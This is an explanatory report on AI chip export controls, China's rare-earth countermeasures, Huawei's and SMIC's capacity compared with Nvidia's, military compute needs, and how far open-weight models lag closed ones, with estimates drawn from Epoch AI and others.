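- Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other arms-embargoed countries.
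- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences, with an exception for companies based in the United States.
- Foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.
- BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the parameters of certain AI models.

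"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about eight months. Training GPT-6 Astra on them would take a century. The threshold allows research and the training of modest models but rules out training at the frontier. Data centres that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

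The rule also gives the United States more information. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). This is the panopticon effect applied to chips. American officials could use the information to decide whom to cut off next.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January and may change it. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over the bureau's claim that some earlier rental arrangements were already illegal.

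### Why the United States needs its allies

American firms design most AI chips, but they make no EUV machines, little high-bandwidth memory and few of the most advanced chips. The United States therefore depends on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep these out of China.

Export controls on chipmaking tools work better when the main supplier countries act together. American and Japanese firms make most of the world's dry-etching machines. If American firms alone stopped selling to China, Japan's Tokyo Electron could take many of their orders, and the American firms would lose sales without slowing Chinese chipmakers much. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

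South Korea matters to the chip supply because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory. Both firms also run large fabs in China that need American equipment and spare parts. In 2025 the United States replaced their open-ended permission to import these with yearly licences, which gives it leverage over both firms.

Taiwan matters because TSMC's checks on its customers determine who gets leading-edge wafers. TSMC made AI chip dies for a customer that passed them to Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls TSMC's failure to carry out basic checks, discovered in 2024, a massive lapse. The rule was already in place, but its effect depended on how well TSMC applied it.

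Washington can also put pressure on its allies through the foreign direct product rule, and some senators want a law to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. But Farrell and Newman agree with the political scientist Daniel Drezner that American power over such networks is most likely to erode if allies decide that Washington is abusing it, because the allies control other hubs and could build alternatives. The allies are especially strong in chips because nobody can replace the Dutch company ASML.

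### China's controls on minerals

China's near-monopolies in refining let it respond with export controls of its own. In August 2023, it began requiring export licences for gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of both metals and of antimony, which is used in ammunition.

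Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made with them, and shipments of magnets collapsed. *Mutually assured recession*, by the asset manager Evli, recounts that Ford had to close a factory in Chicago temporarily in May. In October 2025, China announced much wider controls that closely copied the American foreign direct product rule and would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

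The two governments agreed on a truce a few weeks later. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. It kept its earlier licensing requirements, so it can still slow or refuse individual shipments. Both dates have now passed, and whether the two measures stay on hold depends on the truce, which ABC News described as fragile on 16 November. President Trump left for Asia that day, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026.

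*The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, sets out his and Newman's view that the United States is no longer the only power with chokepoints and is poorly prepared for this. The essay quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's admission that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. China may also have a chokepoint in printed circuit boards. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025) estimates that China makes about half of the world's supply, and warns that losing these boards would probably shut down electronics manufacturing in several American industries, including defence.

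Controls on magnets act faster than controls on chips. A carmaker without magnets stops production within weeks, while a Chinese AI company without new chips can keep using the ones it has and falls behind over several years. That gives China an advantage in a short dispute, though other countries can build rare-earth refineries sooner than China can build an EUV machine.

### Who would lose most if Taiwan's chips stopped?

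A war or blockade around Taiwan would interrupt the chip supply to everyone. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). That is more than the estimated effect of the Covid-19 pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis. The estimate depends on assumptions about a hypothetical war, and chip disruption accounts for only part of the cost.

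Epoch AI found that China's exposure to chip supply shocks was 2.7 times that of the United States. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry and so make it possible to count chips that reach a product indirectly.

Suppose every dollar of electronics contains 20 cents of chips, and every dollar of cars contains 2 cents of chips and 10 cents of electronics. The electronics in the car contain another 2 cents of chips (20% of 10 cents), so each dollar of cars depends on 4 cents of chips in all. A country that produces $50 of electronics and $50 of cars then depends on $12 of chips. A country that produces $10 of each and $80 of services that use no chips depends on only $2.40, so the first country is five times as exposed.

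China probably scores higher for a similar reason. It assembles a large share of the world's phones, computers and cars, while services make up more of the American economy.

The result concerns whole economies, but a shock to Taiwan's chip supply would affect AI developers differently. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and get nearly all their new ones from TSMC, so a shock would abruptly stop their stock from growing. They could keep using the chips they had, and their lead in existing chips would become harder to erode. Chinese developers would lose less new supply because they already get so little.

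That difference matters for deterrence. Many people have assumed that Taiwan's importance to the chip supply discourages a Chinese attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. Lawfare raises the possibility that export controls weaken the shield, because China has less to lose from destroying fabs that no longer make its best chips. Epoch AI's figure is evidence that much of the shield remains. Chinese factories still need enormous numbers of ordinary chips, and the controls don't cover most of those. But governments also consider things other than economic damage before going to war.

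### Do the controls work?

Whether export controls work depends on what they are supposed to do. They haven't kept advanced chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips through 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. It is 90% confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the quantity of AI chips smuggled into China. The median was 530,000 using court cases and journalism about chips missing from legal supply, and 700,000 using evidence about sellers inside China. Known allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000, although most have not yet been tested in court. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of it, but allows for a range of 10 to 80%.

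An earlier median estimate by CNAS (2025) was 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. Epoch AI based part of its model on the CNAS one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

The controls look more successful if their aim is to keep China behind in computing power. The smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies owned legally together came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of what Google alone owned. China's own production does not close the gap, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

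The controls don't explain the whole gap, however. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. The gap is also smaller than it looks because Chinese firms rent chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and an export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

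The most common argument against the controls is that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Chinese AI companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips. Once that supply is unreliable, they buy from Huawei and other domestic firms, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Eventually China no longer needs American chips, and the United States loses both the market and its leverage. The ZTE case supports the first part of the argument, since China's drive for self-reliance intensified soon after the United States cut the company off.

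China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the US export controls of October 2022. Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) puts China's investment at over $150 billion since 2015, with success mostly in less demanding steps such as assembly and packaging. It identifies lithography as the main obstacle to making complete AI chips, and China has found the controls on lithography the hardest to get around. More demand for Huawei's chips doesn't help much if Huawei can't get the machines or memory to make them.

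China's response to the H200 also weakens the case for selling it more chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted by Technopolis News, says that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware. If China turns American chips away, offering them won't keep it dependent. Critics of the controls can answer that Beijing became so determined only after years of restrictions. Both explanations are probably partly true, but lifting the controls now would not restore China's trust in American suppliers.

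A separate objection is the cost to American firms. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the technology think tank ITIF, models a scenario in which the firms first lose 10% of their Chinese revenue and eventually all of it, partly to competitors in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. ITIF warns that they might then spend less on research and fall behind. This concern is serious for makers of ordinary chips, which have plenty of capacity, but much weaker for AI chips during a shortage, because Nvidia can sell to other customers any chips it doesn't sell to China. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, replied that orders for newer chips would make up for it. If the shortage ends, ITIF's objection will regain much of its force.

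The case for controls is strongest for chipmaking machines, because substitutes take longest to develop and one government can restrict the only supplier. Controls on finished chips are useful but can be evaded, because chips are small, valuable and easy to rent out.

### What armed forces need AI chips for

The United States has justified the controls mainly by warning that China's armed forces could use the chips. How much the controls limit those forces depends on the task, because military uses of AI need very different amounts of compute.

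| Task | Compute or memory needed | Hardware that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in a drone's video | 0.26 trillion operations a second | a small module from 2017 |
| Train the object recogniser | about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | one AI chip, for hours |
| Run a large published language model | about 671 GB of memory | one server with eight H200s |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model | about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 670 H100s, for nine months |
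| Train GPT-6 Astra | about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | more than 100,000 GPUs |

The first two rows use the smallest version of YOLOv8, a free program that finds objects in pictures. It needs about 8.7 billion operations per image, or 0.26 trillion a second for video with 30 images a second. Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a credit-card-sized module from 2017, can do about 1.3 trillion operations a second. To train the program, a developer might show it 118,000 images 500 times each. If each showing takes three times as many operations as analysing an image, training takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, four million times less than training the 70-billion-parameter model. A military version would need different images and much testing, but not many more chips.

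Export controls on AI chips can't do much about such systems. Most weapons also rely on older chips throughout their electronics, because weapons stay in service for decades and their chips have to survive heat, vibration and sometimes radiation. China makes plenty of older chips itself. For weapons production, a shortage of circuit boards or of gallium for radars could hurt the United States more directly than a shortage of H200s would hurt China.

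The third row covers a language model with 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of this size in late 2024. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and serve a group of staff officers. Serving a whole army, or having thousands of AI agents search for weaknesses in foreign computer networks, would take many more chips, so the total number in a country begins to matter.

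Public purchase records suggest that China's armed forces have mostly bought AI chips in small quantities. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study, identified 97 individual AI chips in the 2020 contracts it examined. American companies, including Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel, designed nearly all of them, and the study found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. Military buyers got the chips through intermediaries, mostly without breaking the rules in force at the time.

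Small purchases continued after the first controls. In January 2024, Reuters reported that a military unit in Wuxi had issued tenders for three A100s and later one H100. It also reported that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close military ties, had bought six A100s to train a neural network. Six chips are enough to train an object recogniser or adapt a published language model, but far too few to train a large model from scratch. Controls are also least effective against purchases this small, because a buyer can find six chips somewhere.

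In 2025, CSET analysed 2,857 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military had awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that many of the suppliers were young companies outside the traditional state-owned defence industry. Reuters reported in October 2025 that military tenders had begun to mention DeepSeek's models, and that suppliers increasingly promised to use only Chinese hardware. Patent applications from military-linked universities still mentioned Nvidia's A100 more often than Huawei's chips, though the universities may have been using A100s bought before the US export ban.

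Such records leave out secret purchases, which may include the largest, and the computing that armed forces rent or borrow from civilian companies. China's government encourages companies and universities to share technology with the military, so the military may end up using a model trained by a commercial laboratory without buying any chips itself.

The United States also relies on commercial laboratories. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to adapt their models for defence work. That is a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model, so the department benefits from computing that other customers and investors paid for.

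Chip controls affect China's armed forces mostly through its AI companies. If those companies can't train models as good as the American ones, the military has weaker models to adapt for planning, intelligence and cyber operations. It can still put capable small models into drones and missiles. The controls may help preserve an American lead in the largest models, but they won't keep AI out of Chinese weapons.

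## Can China replace the foreign parts of the chain?

China has skilled engineers, plentiful electricity, a government willing to spend heavily, and the same free frameworks as everyone else, but it can't freely buy advanced chips. If any country can make up for missing chips with money and talent, it should be China. Huawei, the phone and telecoms company, designs the country's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese-designed AI compute.

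### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 15% |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 3.8% |

A quarter as many chips, each with 15% of the computing power, provide less than 4% of the compute. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is only 6%. Adding China's other designers, such as Cambricon, would raise the central estimate to about 5%.

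Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, counts as half an H100, while the older 910C counts as 0.76. Huawei shrank the two logic dies in each chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks this was to get more working dies, because the 950 depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC, whereas many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. With 0.3 random defects per square centimetre, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from 14% to 30%.

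The comparison is closer for inference. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 reads its memory twice as fast, so the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

### Why memory is the tightest limit

Huawei can get logic dies more easily than HBM. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that China could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for all its logic dies. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000.

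Until now, foreign memory has filled the gap. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to run out in 2026. Its estimate of this year's production shows how little depends on Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably similar to that in phones |
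| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Half of Huawei's chips this year are 950PRs, which don't use HBM. The 950PR reads its memory at half the speed of a 910C, so Huawei sells it for processing prompts, the part of inference that depends most on arithmetic. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Switching to slower memory has kept Huawei's production growing, but the 950PR is poorly suited to generating answers.

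If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects its output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The gap has two parts, which multiply:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

By 2028, China should have far more memory, but Nvidia's chips will do far more arithmetic per gigabyte than Huawei's. If that advantage stayed at 2.7 times, Huawei's share would rise to over 3%. The main limit on Huawei therefore starts to shift from memory to chip performance.

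For its 2028 figure, Epoch AI assumes that each Nvidia Rubin Ultra chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory, though early reports suggested a terabyte. With a terabyte in each, Nvidia could make far fewer chips from the same memory supply, and the gap might shrink to roughly 25 times. But recent reports say the shortage has led Nvidia to consider less memory per chip.

### The latest on Chinese memory

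CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's B300, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Epoch AI forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures come from SemiAnalysis, which also published the forecast by Patel and colleagues, so the two forecasts are not independent.

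That growth may be behind schedule. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. If that report is right, the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM this year may be too high.

Huawei has moved its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. But *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei told prospective buyers this month to find their own HBM for the chip. The earlier date does little for buyers who can't get that memory.

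Huawei is also working on its own form of HBM. Memory speed is the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each one, so a stack with twice as many wires can run each at half the speed for the same total. Huawei's design has 4,096 wires, twice as many as HBM4, the newest standard. Huawei will describe the design at a conference in San Francisco in February, where CXMT will also present memory research, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*. Huawei is still a long way from making millions of working stacks.

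### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC makes its best chips with ASML's older DUV machines, which print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. A foundry can get lines 40 nanometres apart by printing every second line, then shifting the pattern by 40 nanometres and printing the rest. Even finer patterns take more steps.

Every extra pass needs its own mask, coating and etching, and a machine that exposes each layer three times finishes only a third as many layers per day. Each pass must also line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each pass ruins 1% of the dies. Then 90% of the dies survive with one pass per layer, but only 74% survive with three.

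*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives SMIC's reported yields at 7 nanometres as below 50% in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC. The comparison is rough because yields vary with the size and design of the chip. A government can cover the cost of the wasted wafers. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

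Subsidies can't make the transistors smaller, however. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit about 20% more than its current one, but TSMC is also advancing, so Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last through 2030.

China is trying to build its own lithography machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese DUV machine. That December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about 13 years to get from a prototype to volume production. At twice that pace, a prototype from early 2025 would not reach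 volume production until 2031. Epoch AI also expects nothing useful before 2030.

Huawei's other plan is to stack logic dies on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. Most of the machines for bonding two layers are free of export controls, and China has long experience in packaging. Huawei is starting with phone chips, whose smaller dies are less likely to have defects. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect density, only 12% of the largest AI dies would work, and only about 1% of stacks made from them would have two good dies. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic on a much finer process.

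### Linking more chips together

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 GPUs in one rack. At the 16-bit speeds that Blablová and Rahman list, the CloudMatrix has about 1.8 times the arithmetic power of 72 Nvidia B200s.

That takes much more equipment and electricity. Fast copper cables can't reach across 16 racks, so a CloudMatrix contains 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system draws about four times as much power as Nvidia's rack, or more than twice as much per operation.

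Huawei's next system, due at the end of 2026, connects 8,192 chips. The chips can't all exchange data at full speed at once, because data for a distant chip passes through several shared switches. The software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many parts for each token, may suit this arrangement because their messages are very small. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the arrangement works.

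Larger systems also don't increase the number of chips. Huawei's entire production for 2026 would fill only about 180 of the new systems. The company put off selling Ascend chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China, Shilov reported in September (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and converted that into electrical power. They then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside.

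The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together worth 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by compute.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a larger campus than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100-equivalents. ByteDance may be using it. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, training a model the size of GPT-6 Astra would take almost ten months there and 15 months at Horinger. A Chinese company could therefore attempt such a run on Ascend chips, but the run would occupy one of the country's largest data centres for most of a year.

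Horinger draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, or roughly 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

China can probably afford the extra power. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs about $900 a year per H100-equivalent, while building Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. China's power supply helps it run inefficient chips, but the country still has to make enough of them.

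### Chinese frameworks and CANN

China has its own frameworks. Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016 and Huawei released MindSpore in 2020, both free and open source. They would protect Chinese developers if they ever lost access to PyTorch, but frameworks are the part of the chain that China least needs to replace. Using a Chinese framework also doesn't remove the need for foreign chips. Baidu trained its ERNIE 4.5 models with PaddlePaddle on Nvidia GPUs.

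CUDA is the harder part to replace. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out more than ten years later. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how PyTorch runs on an Ascend chip. An add-on called torch_npu matches each of PyTorch's standard operations with a CANN kernel, and a library called HCCL combines data from many chips, as NCCL does for Nvidia's.

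This works well enough for ordinary research. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) used PyTorch on eight Ascend 910Bs to train a 7-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed about the same.

Large or unusual jobs are harder. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, needs a separate Ascend version that replaces much of the original code and supports only some of its features. Developers have complained that CANN crashes often and is poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their code. It also sent engineers to DeepSeek, which tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia.

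CANN could improve quickly because the chip shortage gives Chinese developers a strong reason to find and fix its faults. Huawei has published much of CANN's code, and the Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming. But Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia for training when they can. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but only for inference.

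### Large models trained on Chinese chips

Several developers have nonetheless trained large models on Chinese chips:

| Model | Parameters | Chips | Reported difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, April 2025) | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend | sudden jumps in the loss |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, May 2025) | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascend | traffic between chips, shortage of memory |
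| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, June 2026) | 1.6 trillion | over 50,000, maker not named | none that forced a return to an earlier checkpoint |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (later training only, July 2026) | 1.6 trillion | Ascend, in CloudMatrix systems | memory, traffic between chips, slow kernels |

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) explains that Huawei solved the first problem by changing how the network rescales numbers between layers. For the second model, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's engineers simulated different designs before testing them on real chips, and reached 30% of the chips' top speed. That is close to Meta's project-wide average of about 25% for its 70-billion-parameter Llama. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the last case, describes further training of a finished model, which usually takes far less compute than training from scratch.

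Meituan is the most striking case because it is a food-delivery company and doesn't design Ascend chips. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls Meituan's LongCat-2.0 the largest model so far trained entirely on Chinese-made chips.

The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to *LongCat-2.0*, the company's description of the model. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training it took about 10²⁵ FLOP. Pangu Ultra, which uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, took about the same. Each run used about a ninetieth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's.

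The arithmetic makes Meituan's account plausible. If its chips were as fast as the 910C and ran at 30% of their top speed, the run would take about 12 million chip-hours, or ten days on 50,000 chips, which is consistent with the "millions of accelerator-hours" Meituan mentions. Outsiders can't confirm which chips were used, because Meituan didn't name their maker, according to The Decoder, and no one can tell from the finished model what hardware trained it.

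Chips designed in China can also contain foreign parts. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls. A teardown of the 910C found South Korean memory. The Pangu models are therefore good evidence that Huawei's designs and software can train a large model, but weaker evidence that China can make the chips alone.

### What the optimists assume

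Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how many chips Huawei can make. The US Commerce Department put China's 2025 production at 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for Huawei alone. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire used deliberately aggressive assumptions of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. Even with those assumptions, Huawei's compute came to only 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

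Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", though he was lobbying to sell more chips there. Liao makes a stronger case in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, arguing that analysts should compare whole systems instead of single chips. China may not need to match Nvidia's chips if it can connect enough weaker ones with good networks and software.

Liao and Epoch AI disagree more about quantity than about engineering. Epoch AI also considers large systems Huawei's greatest strength, but it multiplies chip performance by the number of chips. Better networks raise neither number, though they could raise the share of its rated speed that each chip reaches. If Huawei's chips did twice as much useful work as Nvidia's for the same rated speed, Huawei's 3.8% would become 7.6%.

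The choice of measure matters more for inference. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's measured by memory speed, compared with 1% measured by arithmetic. Developers who mainly want to serve existing models therefore have more reason for optimism than those who want to train a frontier model.

Memory production could change the outlook most. In Epoch AI's most generous scenario, China processes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. China would still be far behind, but it could train models that only a few American companies can train today.

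Some forecasters expect China to overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography and American companies run short of electricity. Both are possible, but to master EUV in time, China would have to turn a prototype into a reliable machine much faster than ASML did.

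## What can those without large chip stocks still do?

Most universities, companies and governments own few AI chips, but they can still benefit from large models in five ways. How useful each one is depends on what they want to do. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, and adapting one falls in between.

| Route | What spreads | Who gains | Hardware still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
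| Open weights | using and adapting models | almost anyone | a phone for a small model, eight top AI chips for the best |
| Cheaper training | training models at an earlier frontier level | well-funded companies | about 2,000 chips for two months, in the best-known case |
| Rented chips | using, adapting and training | anyone who can pay and whom governments allow | none of their own |
| Pooled training | training small and medium-sized models | people who already own GPUs | from one consumer GPU to eight AI chips each |
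| Public computing | research and some training | researchers and start-ups | none of their own |

### How far behind are open weights?

The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared it with closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters. The method is to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as an open model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

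Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the closed models with 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Other comparisons find a longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how open models handle new work.

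Kimi K3.1 Pro's results support this. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it came only 13th in Agent Arena, a ranking based on the results of long tasks set by real users, though it was still the best open model there. Three months is therefore a favourable estimate, and it also leaves out any stronger models that laboratories have not released.

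A lag of three months, or even ten, hardly matters to many users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models to automate repetitive work such as back-office tasks. It says that open models make this work much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible. Someone who sorts invoices can wait for an open model, but someone defending a network against attackers who have the newest closed model may not be able to.

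### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The selection changes from token to token, so the operator has to keep all of them in memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

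The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), because the format also stores scaling factors and probably keeps some parameters at higher precision.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| Top consumer graphics card | 32 GB | 49 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 12 |
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 6 |

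Data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight. One server of B300s has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, which leaves some 740 gigabytes for users' text and the model's replies once the model is loaded. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, ran the model on one such server, and AMD published instructions for running its predecessor, Kimi K3, on eight MI355Xs. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, probably because most operators want to serve many people quickly. Older chips also work, but according to Thunder Compute, H100s have to convert the model's 4-bit numbers as they run. Huawei supports the model on its Ascend chips.

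Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs $40,000, which puts the eight chips at $320,000. A university department or a medium-sized company could afford that, but many would do better to pay by the token. Thunder Compute lists Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens on Moonshot's own service, so $320,000 would buy about 21 billion output tokens. Owning the server makes more sense for heavy users and for those whose data must stay on site.

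Small models need much less computing power. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

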